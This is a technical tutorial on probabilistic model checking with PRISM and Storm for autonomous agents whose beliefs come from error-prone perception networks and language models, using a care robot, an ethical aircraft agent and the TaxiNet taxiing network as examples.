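# Probabilistic model checking of agents with measured perception and translation errors

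## Verified decision rules that depend on unreliable inputs

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to satisfy a requirement written in formal logic. Engineers describe the system as a mathematical model with a probability on each step, and a program calculates the probability that the requirement is met, either exactly or to a precision they set. They typically use it to check communication protocols and machines with noisy sensors. They can also use it to check an autonomous agent that has to follow an ethical rule, such as calling for help when a person needs it.

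Researchers can already prove that an agent's decision rules are correct. But the inputs to those rules often come from neural networks, which misread some of the scenes and sentences they process, and a correct rule applied to a wrong input can produce a harmful action. One response is to measure how often the networks err, enter those rates in a probabilistic model of the agent, and compute how often the whole agent breaks the rule it is supposed to follow.

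### An agent in two parts

Many autonomous systems separate decision-making from sensing and steering. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe the usual design in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. A control system runs the tight feedback loops between sensors and motors, and a symbolic program makes the high-level decisions. Between the two, an abstraction engine turns measurements into statements, such as converting precise coordinates into "the vehicle is close enough to its target".

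The symbolic program makes the agent's decisions and is the part that formal methods can verify. It works from beliefs, which are statements that it treats as true but that may be false. A programmer gives it plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the current beliefs, and a list of actions.

Learned components now supply many of the beliefs. A perception component is a trained network that turns sensor data into beliefs, such as "there is a person on the floor". A language model can do the same with text. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring formal arguments, a language model turns a plain-English request into a candidate formal statement, and a symbolic engine computes what follows from it. The user sees the exact formal statement before it takes effect, so they may catch a translation error, where the model turns a text into the wrong belief or formula. When a robot talks with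 a frail resident, nobody checks its translations this way.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, recommend this division for ethical agents. Several "evidential reasoners" would each assess one ethical feature of the situation, and a declarative "arbiter" would weigh the results. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. They also found that little work had gone into the evidence. The published case studies they surveyed either used very simple evidential reasoning or had an oracle supply the information in the right form.

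### A proof about beliefs

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an agent an ethical policy and proved that it chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four authors, shows how such a proof works, using an agent called Ethan that they built to control an unmanned aircraft.

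Ethan follows ordinary plans while they work. When it has none left, it asks an external planner for new ones, and the planner lists the ethical concerns that each plan might violate. Each concern has a rank, with higher ranks for graver violations. Ethan compares the plans' gravest violations first and, if those are equal, moves down the ranks until one plan has fewer.

In one test scenario another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so Ethan turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

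| Plan | Concerns it may violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | no collision with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | no collision with aircraft (4), no collision with objects on the ground (3), the 500-feet rule (2) |

Ethan turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base.

The researchers checked this behaviour with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program through every course it can take. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. Then they verified four formulas, one for each concern. The formula for ground collisions, concern φ3, reads:

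□(B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))

The box means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". If Ethan believes that its chosen plan violates φ3, it also believes that every untried plan violates φ3 or the more serious φ4. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 model states.

Both halves of the formula use the belief operator B, so they describe only what Ethan believes. If the aircraft's collision sensor fails to report the intruder, Ethan keeps cruising and selects no plan that violates any concern, and all four formulas remain true up to the moment of impact. They also remain true if the planner attaches the wrong concerns to a plan, though this could not happen in the experiment because Dennis and colleagues used hard-coded stand-ins for the planner.

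Dennis and colleagues deliberately restricted verification to the agent's beliefs. Their 2013 account of the method replaces the usual safety property □¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens") with □B¬bad ("the agent never believes that something bad happens"). Proving the first property requires a model of the outside world, and the assumptions in such a model are so deeply embedded that even the modellers may overlook them. Proving the second requires only the program and a list of the perceptions that can reach it. The model checker tries every combination of those perceptions, so the result holds for any sensor output. The researchers say that the guarantee covers the system's decisions, not its external effects.

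The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would decide as a human operator would on the same information. That is a reasonable standard for the decision core, because a pilot's judgement is not at fault when the radar fails. But a regulator licensing the aircraft also needs to know how often it will hit something. Checking every combination of inputs cannot provide that rate, because it treats a false report that occurs once in a million flights the same as one that occurs every day.

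Engineers still use this kind of proof. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same model checker, and one of its sample properties is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot in the wrong room satisfies that property if a localisation error makes it believe it is at the goal. According to *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda, it is hard to connect neural perception, symbolic reasoning and guarantees about the whole system's behaviour using existing verification techniques.

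### Markov chains, decision processes and two model checkers

Probabilities are one way to make the connection. The simplest model that uses them is the Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

Take a trolley robot that crosses a hospital corridor again and again. It has three states: waiting to cross (0), safely across (1), and collided with someone (2). Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, an absurdly low figure that keeps the arithmetic visible. In the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the chain looks like this:

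```
dtmc
module trolley
  x : [0..2] init 0;
  [] x=0 -> 0.8:(x'=1) + 0.2:(x'=2);
  [] x=1 -> (x'=0);
  [] x=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain. Each line with an arrow is a command, with a condition on the left and the possible outcomes on the right. The first of the three commands is an example from PRISM's manual. The second sends the trolley back to wait for its next crossing, and the third keeps it in the collision state permanently.

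Questions to the model checker are written as formulas in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its central operator, P, refers to the probability that a run of the system satisfies a property over time. F means "eventually", G "always" and U "until", and each can have a limit on the number of steps. The query `P=? [ F<=3 x=2 ]` returns the probability of a collision within three steps. Three steps allow two attempts, so the answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

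Without the limit, the probability of a collision rises to 1. Write p for the probability of an eventual collision from the waiting state. The trolley either collides at once, with probability 0.2, or gets across and returns to the same state, with probability 0.8, so p = 0.2 + 0.8p, which gives p = 1. Any machine that runs forever with a constant risk of an accident will eventually have one, so a requirement on such a machine needs a time limit.

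Model checkers solve equations of this kind for models with very many states. They most often use value iteration, which *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes as computing closer and closer approximations to the true value. The standard version can stop too early, so PRISM and the newer tool Storm also offer variants with guaranteed precision.

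The probabilities of some events may be unknown, such as which of two speeds a trolley's operator will choose or when a visitor will step into the corridor. A Markov decision process (MDP) handles this by allowing several actions in a state, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions, a function that gives a distribution over next states for each available action, and labels such as "unsafe" on the states. A policy is a rule that picks an action at each point, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next. A Markov chain is an MDP with one choice per state.

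To turn the trolley into an MDP, change `dtmc` to `mdp` and add a slow crossing that succeeds with probability 0.9:

```
  [slow] x=0 -> 0.9:(x'=1) + 0.1:(x'=2);
```

The query now has two answers. `Pmax=?` gives the worst case over all policies, which is 0.36, for a trolley that always takes the fast crossing. `Pmin=?` gives the best case, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, for a trolley that always goes slowly. An MDP satisfies a requirement with a bound, such as "the probability of a collision within three steps is at most 0.3", only if the requirement holds under every policy. This requirement fails because the worst case of 0.36 exceeds 0.3, even though some policies meet it.

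Storm reads PRISM's modelling language, so an engineer can run much the same model in both tools and compare the results. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) report in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that Storm solved more problems than its competitors in a 2019 comparison and was generally faster. PRISM had features that Storm then lacked, including analysis of games between several players. Either tool is adequate for a small agent with a few error rates.

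### A care robot with invented numbers

The running example is a robot in the home of an elderly resident. All its numbers are invented.

A perception component watches the resident for signs of distress and misses 4% of real cases. When it detects distress, the robot asks whether it should call someone. A language model reads the reply and passes the decision core a belief that the resident either consents or refuses. The core's only rule is to call for help if it has a belief that the resident is in distress and no belief that the resident has refused. It therefore also calls for help when distress is detected but the resident cannot answer.

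The language model errs in both directions, at different rates:

| What the resident meant | Read as consent | Read as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 95% | 5% |
| Refusal | 3% | 97% |

This is a confusion matrix in percentages. The original form counts how often the classifier gave each answer for each true label, and dividing each count by its row total gives the rates. A single accuracy figure would combine the rows, so if nearly all residents in a test said yes, it would hardly reflect how the model classifies a no. The perception component has its own matrix, whose other row, for residents who are well, would contain the false alarms. The example omits these by starting from real distress.

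The robot can fail in three ways. It can miss the resident's distress and never ask. It can mistake a yes for a no and leave the resident without the help they wanted, or mistake a no for a yes and bring in someone they had declined to see. In all three cases the core has followed its rule exactly, and a proof like Ethan's would still hold.

Rates like these are meaningful only if the testers used independent sampling, which means drawing each test case separately from the same population, so that the result on one case gives no information about the result on the next. A thousand video frames of one fall are not independent, so they amount to something closer to one case than to a thousand.

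The measured rates also describe only the test conditions, and they may not hold under distribution shift, when the conditions of use are different. If the testers filmed actors in a bright laboratory and the resident lies under a blanket at night, the 4% rate may not apply to the resident. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026), which presents a method for giving planners formally guaranteed sets of beliefs, warns that such guarantees may encourage over-trust. It advises users to check the perception model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its actual success) in the setting where they will deploy it.

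To get from the separate error rates to a figure for the whole robot, an engineer goes through these steps:

1. Verify the decision core on its own, and list every belief that it takes from a learned component.
2. Model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov chain or an MDP, and write the ethical requirement as a PCTL query.
3. Test the perception component on labelled cases, and enter its error rates as transition probabilities.
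4. Replace single rates with ranges where the test set is small or the errors tend to occur together.
5. Measure the language model's translation errors and, where they are too frequent, use conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible readings in place of one.
6. Run the model checker, then repeat the measurements and the run for the conditions in which people will use the agent.
7. Decide what claim about the agent's ethical behaviour the resulting number can support.

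## Modelling the agent and stating the ethical requirement as a probability

Ethan's proof needed only beliefs, but to compute how often an agent does wrong, an engineer also has to model the facts those beliefs should match. The model therefore has two sets of variables. For the care robot, the facts are whether the resident is in distress, whether they want help, and whether the robot has called anyone. The beliefs are what the perception component and the language model have passed to the decision core. The networks' error rates appear only in the steps that set a belief from a fact.

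### The care robot in PRISM

In each episode the robot senses, forms beliefs, decides and acts, and the variable `step` keeps these in order. A single command handles both sensing and forming beliefs here, because a confusion matrix maps the fact directly to the belief.

```
dtmc
const int w;                     // 1 = wants help, 2 = declines it

module carerobot
  // facts
  distress : bool init true;
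  wish     : [1..2] init w;
  called   : bool init false;
  // beliefs
  b_distress : bool init false;
  b_reply    : [0..2] init 0;    // 0 = none, 1 = consents, 2 = refuses
  // the core's decision, and the order of events
  choice : bool init false;      // true = call for help
  step   : [0..4] init 0;

  // sense and believe
  [] step=0 & distress -> 0.96:(b_distress'=true)&(step'=1)
                        + 0.04:(step'=2);
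  [] step=1 & wish=1 -> 0.95:(b_reply'=1)&(step'=2)
                      + 0.05:(b_reply'=2)&(step'=2);
  [] step=1 & wish=2 -> 0.03:(b_reply'=1)&(step'=2)
                      + 0.97:(b_reply'=2)&(step'=2);
  // decide
  [] step=2 -> (choice'=(b_distress & b_reply!=2))&(step'=3);
  // act
  [] step=3 -> (called'=choice)&(step'=4);
  [] step=4 -> true;
endmodule
```

The line under "decide" is the core's rule, and it uses only beliefs. If a modeller wrote `wish` there by mistake instead of `b_reply`, the modelled robot would know the person's wish directly, and the computed failure rate would be too low. The line under "act" carries out the decision. The action always succeeds in this version, but an engineer could add a chance that the phone line is down.

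The first requirement is that a distressed resident who wants help gets a call. With `w=1`, the query `P=? [ F step=4 & !called ]` returns the probability that the episode ends without one:

1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.088

The agent fails in 4% of episodes because it misses distress, and in a further 0.96 × 0.05 = 4.8% because it misreads a yes. The language model therefore causes slightly more of the failures, which is useful to know if an engineer has time to improve only one of the networks.

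The second requirement is that the robot makes no call against a refusal. With `w=2`, `P=? [ F called ]` returns

0.96 × 0.03 = 0.029

because the robot has to detect the distress before it can ask and misread the answer. Both products assume that the language model errs at the same rate whatever the perception component has just done, which later measurements may contradict.

The two figures should be read together, because a robot can meet the second requirement perfectly by doing nothing. If its camera is broken, it never asks anyone anything, so it never calls against a refusal.

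### From agent program to model

The care robot's rule fits on one line, but real agent programs can have dozens of plans. An engineer who translates them into PRISM by hand may verify a model that differs slightly from the program that runs. Several groups have therefore automated the translation.

In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster adapted AJPF, the model checker used to verify Ethan, to export the states it explores. As AJPF runs through an agent program, it numbers each state it reaches and records the transitions between states and the propositions that hold in each. It already branched wherever the program made a random choice, but it did not record how likely each branch was. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a Java class called `Choice` for the chance events in the agent's simulated surroundings. In an ordinary run, `Choice` picks one option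 at random. Under AJPF, it tries every option and labels each branch with its probability. The export writes the result as a Markov chain for PRISM, with one variable for the state number and one for each proposition the engineer wants to ask about.

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, designed the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) architecture for translation into PRISM code. The programmer writes plans and probabilities in a restricted form of English, and a script converts the text. The generated model has one variable for each belief and one for each plan, which records the agent's progress through that plan. Each reasoning cycle takes two steps, first updating the beliefs and then advancing the plans. The model is a Markov chain if every plan has its own trigger, because the agent never has to choose between plans,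 and an MDP if plans share a trigger.

vGOAL, a language for specifying the decisions of several agents at once, has a translator to Storm. It works in two passes, as Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, explain. The first runs the language's own decision procedure to find every reachable combination of the agents' beliefs and current goals. The second attaches probabilities from a list in which the programmer states how often each action succeeds. An earlier translator for GOAL, the language on which vGOAL builds, produced PRISM code that both model checkers accept, according to *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022).

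The largest models in the three papers took very different times:

| Translation | States | Producing the model | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF to PRISM | 408 | 19 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| LISA to PRISM | 270,268 | 38 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| vGOAL to Storm | 45,743 | 6.9 hours | 36 minutes |

The timings in the table come from different computers, programs and queries, so they can't be compared directly, but they do suggest which steps take the most time. AJPF and the vGOAL translator are slow because they have to execute the agent's reasoning to discover each state. LISA's script only rewrites text, which takes some tens of milliseconds, and leaves PRISM to build the states. In all three cases, producing the model took much longer than checking it, so an engineer can generate a model once and check many ethical queries against it in little extra time.

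Yang and Holvoet also argue that Storm is much faster than PRISM, comparing Storm's time of about 0.14 seconds on their own model with the 1.3 seconds PRISM took on a 98-state model in the AJPF experiments. This comparison is weak because PRISM took 1.3 seconds on all five AJPF models, which ranged from 16 to 408 states, and Dennis and colleagues attribute most of that time to fixed overheads. The detailed timings for vGOAL compare Storm with NuSMV, a non-probabilistic model checker, and include no runs of PRISM.

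The probabilities in vGOAL are the success rates of actions such as picking up a workpiece, so an engineer would have to add perception errors. In the second pass, the translator treats an action with no stated probability as having probability 1, and it rescales the probabilities out of a state if they do not add up to 1. If the programmer leaves a choice between two actions open without stating probabilities, each action therefore gets a probability of 1/2. The result is an average that hides the worst case, which an MDP would have kept.

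LISA attaches probabilities to perception, but Izzo and colleagues describe no separate variables for facts. In their example, a mine-hunting boat's program gives the percept "sea state is too high" a probability of 0.5, and nothing in the model records whether the sea really is rough. An engineer can therefore use the model to check how the boat behaves on that belief, but not how often the belief is false. The published result is a probability of at least 0.636 that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps. If `mission_complete` is one of the belief variables, this is only the probability that the boat believes it has completed the mission. LISA lets the probability of a percept depend on other beliefs, so an engineer could get round the sea-state problem by entering the true sea state as an extra "belief" that no plan reads and making the percept depend on it.

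### Telling a wrong choice from a wrong belief

The AJPF export keeps the two apart from the start. Besides the belief operator B, its property language has an operator A for the agent's last action and an operator P for what is there to perceive, whether or not the agent has noticed. (This P has nothing to do with PRISM's P for probability.) Dennis and colleagues tried it on an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a looming collision only 90% of the time. AJPF checked a property of the decision core:

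B(collision) → ◇A(evade)

If the agent believes that a collision is coming, it eventually evades. PRISM then computed the probability of a property with the fact in place of the belief:

□(P(collision) → ◇A(evade))

The computed probability was 0.9. The core always evades when it believes there is a danger, so the remaining 0.1 is due entirely to radar errors. The example is simple enough to predict the result by hand, and Dennis and colleagues used this kind of agreement between predicted and computed results to validate their translation.

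The care robot allows the same separation. A choice is wrong if it departs from the rule, given the beliefs that the core has at that moment:

```
P=? [ F step=3 & !(choice <=> (b_distress & b_reply!=2)) ]
```

A belief is wrong if it is missing or does not match the fact:

```
P=? [ F step=3 & (!b_distress | (b_reply!=0 & b_reply!=wish)) ]
```

For a resident who wants help, the first query returns 0 and the second 0.088, so wrong beliefs account for every failure. The zero proves little here, because the modeller wrote the same rule into both the model and the query. In an exported model, the decision comes from running the actual program, so a zero is evidence about how that program behaves.

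Suppose a programmer forgets the condition about refusals, so the core calls whenever it believes there is distress. The chance that a consenting resident gets no call falls from 0.088 to 0.04, so the faulty robot does better than the correct one on that requirement. The wrong-choice query detects the fault, returning 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. In those episodes, the language model misreads a yes as a no, but the core ignores the apparent refusal and makes the call the resident wanted. When a resident does refuse, the robot now calls against their wishes 96% of the time.

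### What form the requirement can take

The requirement "The robot should call for help when a resident needs it" can be written as several formulas, which give different values for the same robot. The examples below add two invented figures: twelve episodes of distress in a year, and four in five residents wanting help.

| Form | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per encounter | A resident who wants help gets no call in one episode | 0.088 |
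| Over a time horizon | This happens at least once in twelve episodes | 0.67 |
| Conditional on the duty arising | No call, given distress and a wish for help | 0.088 |
| Expected harm | Average harm per episode: 10 points for a missing call, 1 for an unwanted one | 0.71 |
| Worst case | Highest chance of a wrong outcome, whichever the resident wants | 0.088 |

The engineer turns a query into a requirement that the robot can pass or fail by replacing `=?` with a bound. For example, the robot satisfies `P<=0.1 [ F step=4 & !called ]`.

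The time horizon changes the figure most. If errors are independent between episodes, the probability of at least one failure in twelve episodes is 1 − 0.912¹² = 0.67. A family told that the robot is "91% reliable" may not realise that it is more likely than not to fail their mother at least once within the year.

In an early PRISM study, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled an aircraft that has to turn right when another approaches head-on. Its sensor recognises the danger 95% of the time. They computed a probability of 0.867 that, throughout the flight, the aircraft is in its avoidance state whenever an object is approaching. Part of the drop from 0.95 probably comes from flights with more than one approach, since a single miss violates the property. The probability would be 0.90 with two approaches and 0.86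 with three.

The query behind the 0.867 computes the probability that the statement "if an object is approaching, then avoid" holds, and the statement is also true of a flight that never meets another aircraft. Webster and colleagues instead read the figure as a conditional probability, the share of runs with an approaching object in which the aircraft turns right. The difference matters more when the duty arises rarely. Suppose the resident is in distress on one evening in a hundred and always wants help. The statement "if there is distress, the robot calls" then holds on 99.9% of evenings, although the robot fails to call on 8.8% of the evenings when the resident is in distress. To get the conditional probability of failure, the engineer can start the model at the point where the duty has arisen, as the care robot's model does, or divide the probability that the duty arises and goes unmet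 by the probability that it arises. In this example, the division gives 0.00088 / 0.01 = 0.088.

PRISM computes expected harm using rewards, which are numbers attached to states or actions and added up along a run. The operator R, used in place of P, returns the average total. The weights in the table give 0.8 × 10 × 0.088 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.029 = 0.71 points per episode. With the same weights, the faulty robot that ignores refusals causes only 0.51 points, because it misses fewer people who want help and an unwanted call has a low weight. Minimising this average would therefore mean choosing the robot that overrides every refusal it hears. Ethan's ranking rules out that kind of trade, since no number of minor violations can outweigh a graver one. An engineer who wants refusals to have the same protection should give them a separate bound and leave them out of the average.

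To compute a worst case, the engineer has to specify what varies. In the table, this is the resident's wish, which the engineer can leave open by turning the model into an MDP and asking for `Pmax`. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) takes the worst case over starting positions instead. Its domestic robot shares a 7 × 7 grid with a person who has memory loss and moves about at random. The robot has to reach and serve the person within a time limit without exceeding a speed limit. PRISM found the robot's best possible behaviour from each starting state, then reported the state with the lowest probability of success.

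The robot could not do the job with a speed limit of one cell per cycle and one cycle to finish. When the battery was reasonably charged, the researchers considered three settings acceptable: a speed of 4 with 4 cycles, 3 with 5, or 2 with 6. They preferred the slowest for safety. Because PRISM picked the robot's moves, these results describe the best any controller could do in that home, and a particular controller may do worse. To test a finished robot, an engineer would fix its decision rules and let only the surroundings vary.

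Morse and colleagues also warn that the result is only as accurate as the probabilities assigned to the surroundings, and that choosing them takes evidence or domain knowledge. Simulation is one possible source of these probabilities. In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues propose running small simulations of individual actions and using the results as numbers in the larger model.

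### A robot, two people and a hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) produced both a proof and a probability for the same ethical robot. They rebuilt a system that Winfield and others had earlier tested on small physical robots. The robot is trying to reach a target, and two people are in danger of walking into a hole. The robot can save them by getting in their way.

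Before every move, a component called a consequence engine simulates each available action and lists what would happen to the humans and to the robot. It keeps the actions with the least bad outcome for the humans and, among those, the ones with the least bad outcome for the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its target. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may block someone's path to save them from falling into the hole, because a fall counts as worse than a collision.

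AJPF needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the physical arena with a 5 × 5 grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and the two humans started in a column along one side. At each time step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because they sometimes do. In some positions the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in itself before it got there. The researchers then added two percepts, one for a human in danger and one for a safe path to that human. The percepts had no effect on what the robot did, but they let AJPF verify a more careful property for the first human, h1:

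□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

Here r is the robot. If r believes that h1 is in danger and that it has a path to h1, it never comes to believe that h1 has fallen into the hole. The same property held for the second human, h2.

The researchers also checked the consequence engine on its own, without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible results, giving 65,536 combinations across the four actions. AJPF confirmed that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action has the same predicted result, and that it sacrifices the robot only if every alternative would also sacrifice the robot or would harm a human.

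Then they exported the grid model to PRISM. Human 1 never falls into the hole. Human 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

These probabilities describe how the humans move. They include no perception errors, because the simulated robot always perceives the grid correctly. The value 0.71875 is consistent with this, since it is exactly 23/32, the kind of fraction that comes from a series of fair coin tosses. An engineer who wanted to know how often a robot with a faulty camera would lose someone would have to add the camera's error rate to the model as another chance event, as in the radar example.

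Human 2 does so badly because of the robot's first move. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until they have taken a step. By then it has moved to the far corner, the safe square closest to its target, and the hole is between it and human 2. Its beliefs were true and the engine applied its ranking correctly. But the engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot take into account that a harmless move now may leave only bad ones later. The wrong-choice and wrong-belief queries would both return zero for this robot, and only a query about what happens to the humans reveals the problem.

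The grid model predicted the physical robots' results poorly. With two "humans" to save, the robots rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. PRISM's exact calculation for the grid model had the robot always saving human 1 and saving both with a probability of 0.28. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole arena in one step, and to the way the humans move.

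### The objection that a duty is not a rate

Some readers will object to putting a bound on the probability of wrongdoing. The robot ought to respect every refusal by every resident, but a requirement like `P<=0.05 [ F called ]` seems to let it override one refusal in twenty. A carer who promised to respect 95% of refusals would have misunderstood consent.

The objection would succeed if the rate were part of the robot's rule, but it is not. The core never chooses to call when it believes that the resident has refused, and PRISM can confirm this in the same model that yields the error rate:

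```
P>=1 [ G !(step=3 & b_reply=2 & choice) ]
```

This holds without exception, yet the query for a call against a refusal returns 0.029, because the requirement concerns what the core believes and the query concerns what the resident actually said. The duty remains absolute in the robot's decision-making, and the probability measures how often the robot fails to fulfil it in the world. Similarly, a nurse who mishears "no" as "yes" has not decided that refusals don't matter, but a hospital that finds its nurses mishearing three refusals in a hundred has a reason to change how they ask.

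So the rate is mainly the responsibility of the people who build, approve and install the robot. They have a duty to keep such errors rare, which they can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The objection still partly holds, because someone has to decide whether 0.029 is low enough, and a model checker can't make that ethical decision. Knowing the rate also weakens the excuse that the robot acted on its best beliefs, since the designers knew in advance how often those beliefs would be wrong and could have done something about it.

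They could have the robot ask twice, for instance, and call only if neither answer sounds like a refusal. If the two misreadings were independent, an optimistic assumption for the same voice in the same room, the chance of a call against a refusal would drop from 0.029 to 0.96 × 0.03² = 0.0009. But a resident who wants help would have two chances to be misunderstood, and the probability that they get no call would rise from 0.088 to 1 − 0.96 × 0.95² = 0.134. Neither version of the robot overrides a refusal it has recognised. Choosing between them means deciding how many more people may go without help so that fewer get a call they refused.

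## Turning perception test results into transition probabilities

The care robot's error rates were invented, but the rates for a real perception component have to come from tests. Earlier work on robots with faulty sensors assumed that the error probabilities were known. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to build a Markov chain from a confusion matrix. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to an aircraft that steers by camera and published the complete model.

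### The construction, step by step

A perception network can have millions of parameters, and nobody can define in logic which pixels make up a pedestrian. The method avoids both problems by treating the network as a black box and recording only how often it gives each answer.

1. Choose a finite set of true states, such as "left of the line" and "right of the line". They must be detailed enough to express both the controller's choices and the harm in question.
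2. Replace the camera and the network with a single map, α. One true state can produce many different images, depending on light and weather, so the camera gives a distribution over images, and the network turns each image into an estimated state. The map α combines the two: α(s, s′) is the probability that the network reports s′ when the true state is s.
3. Run the network on labelled images of every state. The rates in the resulting confusion matrix are the estimates of α.
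4. Write each row as a command that sets the estimate from the true state. Then add the controller, which picks an action from the estimate, and the dynamics, which change the true state according to the action. The new true state produces the next estimate, so the model runs in a loop.

Badithela and colleagues carry out the last step with a short algorithm. For every state and every reading, the algorithm looks up where the controller would take the system and adds the reading's probability to that transition. If two readings lead to the same move, their probabilities go into the same transition, so confusing one with the other has no effect at that point.

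The map has one entry for each pair of states, regardless of the network's size. Its accuracy depends on the test images being independent samples of what the camera will see in use, and on the distribution of camera images staying the same.

### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

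Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the distances into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the headings into three. On 11,108 test images, the heading estimates came out as follows:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

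The probability of reading a straight heading correctly is 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. The three rows become three PRISM commands, in which `he` is the true heading, `he_est` the estimate, and 0, 1 and 2 stand for straight, left and right:

```
[] he=0 -> 0.675:(he_est'=0) + 0.304:(he_est'=1) + 0.021:(he_est'=2);
[] he=1 -> 0.043:(he_est'=0) + 0.957:(he_est'=1);
[] he=2 -> 0.377:(he_est'=0) + 0.107:(he_est'=1) + 0.516:(he_est'=2);
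```

A second matrix gives the commands for `cte`, the cross-track error (the distance from the line). The model draws the two estimates independently. A joint matrix for position and heading would be more precise but would have 15 rows to fill instead of eight.

The controller and the dynamics contain no randomness. If the estimates are "on the line" and "heading left", the controller turns right. If the aircraft is in fact already heading right, that turn takes it past the permitted angle:

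```
[] cte_est=0 & he_est=1 & pc=3 -> (a'=2)&(pc'=4);
[] he=2 & a=2 & pc=4 & k<N -> (he'=-1)&(pc'=5);
```

Here `a=2` is a right turn, `pc` keeps the stages in order as `step` did for the care robot, and −1 marks an error state. The constant N limits the length of the run.

Boeing specified two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, or it will be off the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line, or it will be hard to manoeuvre. The queries for the probability of violating each property are `P=? [ F cte=-1 ]` and `P=? [ F he=-1 ]`, respectively.

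Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far against N, for an aircraft that starts on the line and heads straight. For N = 4, which allows three moves, a hand calculation from their published model gives 0.0091 for leaving the taxiway and 0.017 for turning too far. They also compute confidence intervals, because the matrix entries are estimates.

These risks are much lower than the network's error rates. TaxiNet misclassifies the position in 38% of images and the heading in 30%, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than one run in a hundred. Most errors cause a small deviation, which the controller can correct after the next image.

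Nearly all the runs that leave the taxiway within three moves follow one path. The network reads a straight heading as left, so the controller turns right, leaving the aircraft right of the line and heading right. The network then fails to detect this clearly enough, so the controller goes straight and the aircraft drifts to the far right. The same error happens again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The three moves have probabilities of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, whose product is about 0.0091.

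An engineer could not have found this path from the network's accuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that TaxiNet does not make "blatant" errors that put the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, and their matrix has only eight such cases. But the network confuses left and right headings more often. It read 211 of the 1,972 right headings as left, and this error can make the controller turn further right.

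### A guard that rejects doubtful images

The researchers also tested a run-time guard that checks each image and rejects those the network is likely to misread. To build it, they ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the activity of the neurons in its last three hidden layers. A decision-tree algorithm then found patterns of activity that occurred only when the estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern combined eight conditions on individual neurons and matched 755 images.

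The guard rejects any image that matches one of the selected rules, and the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. In the main test set, 9,125 of the 11,108 images passed. TaxiNet had classified the heading correctly in only 42% of the rejected images, so the guard caught many of the bad readings.

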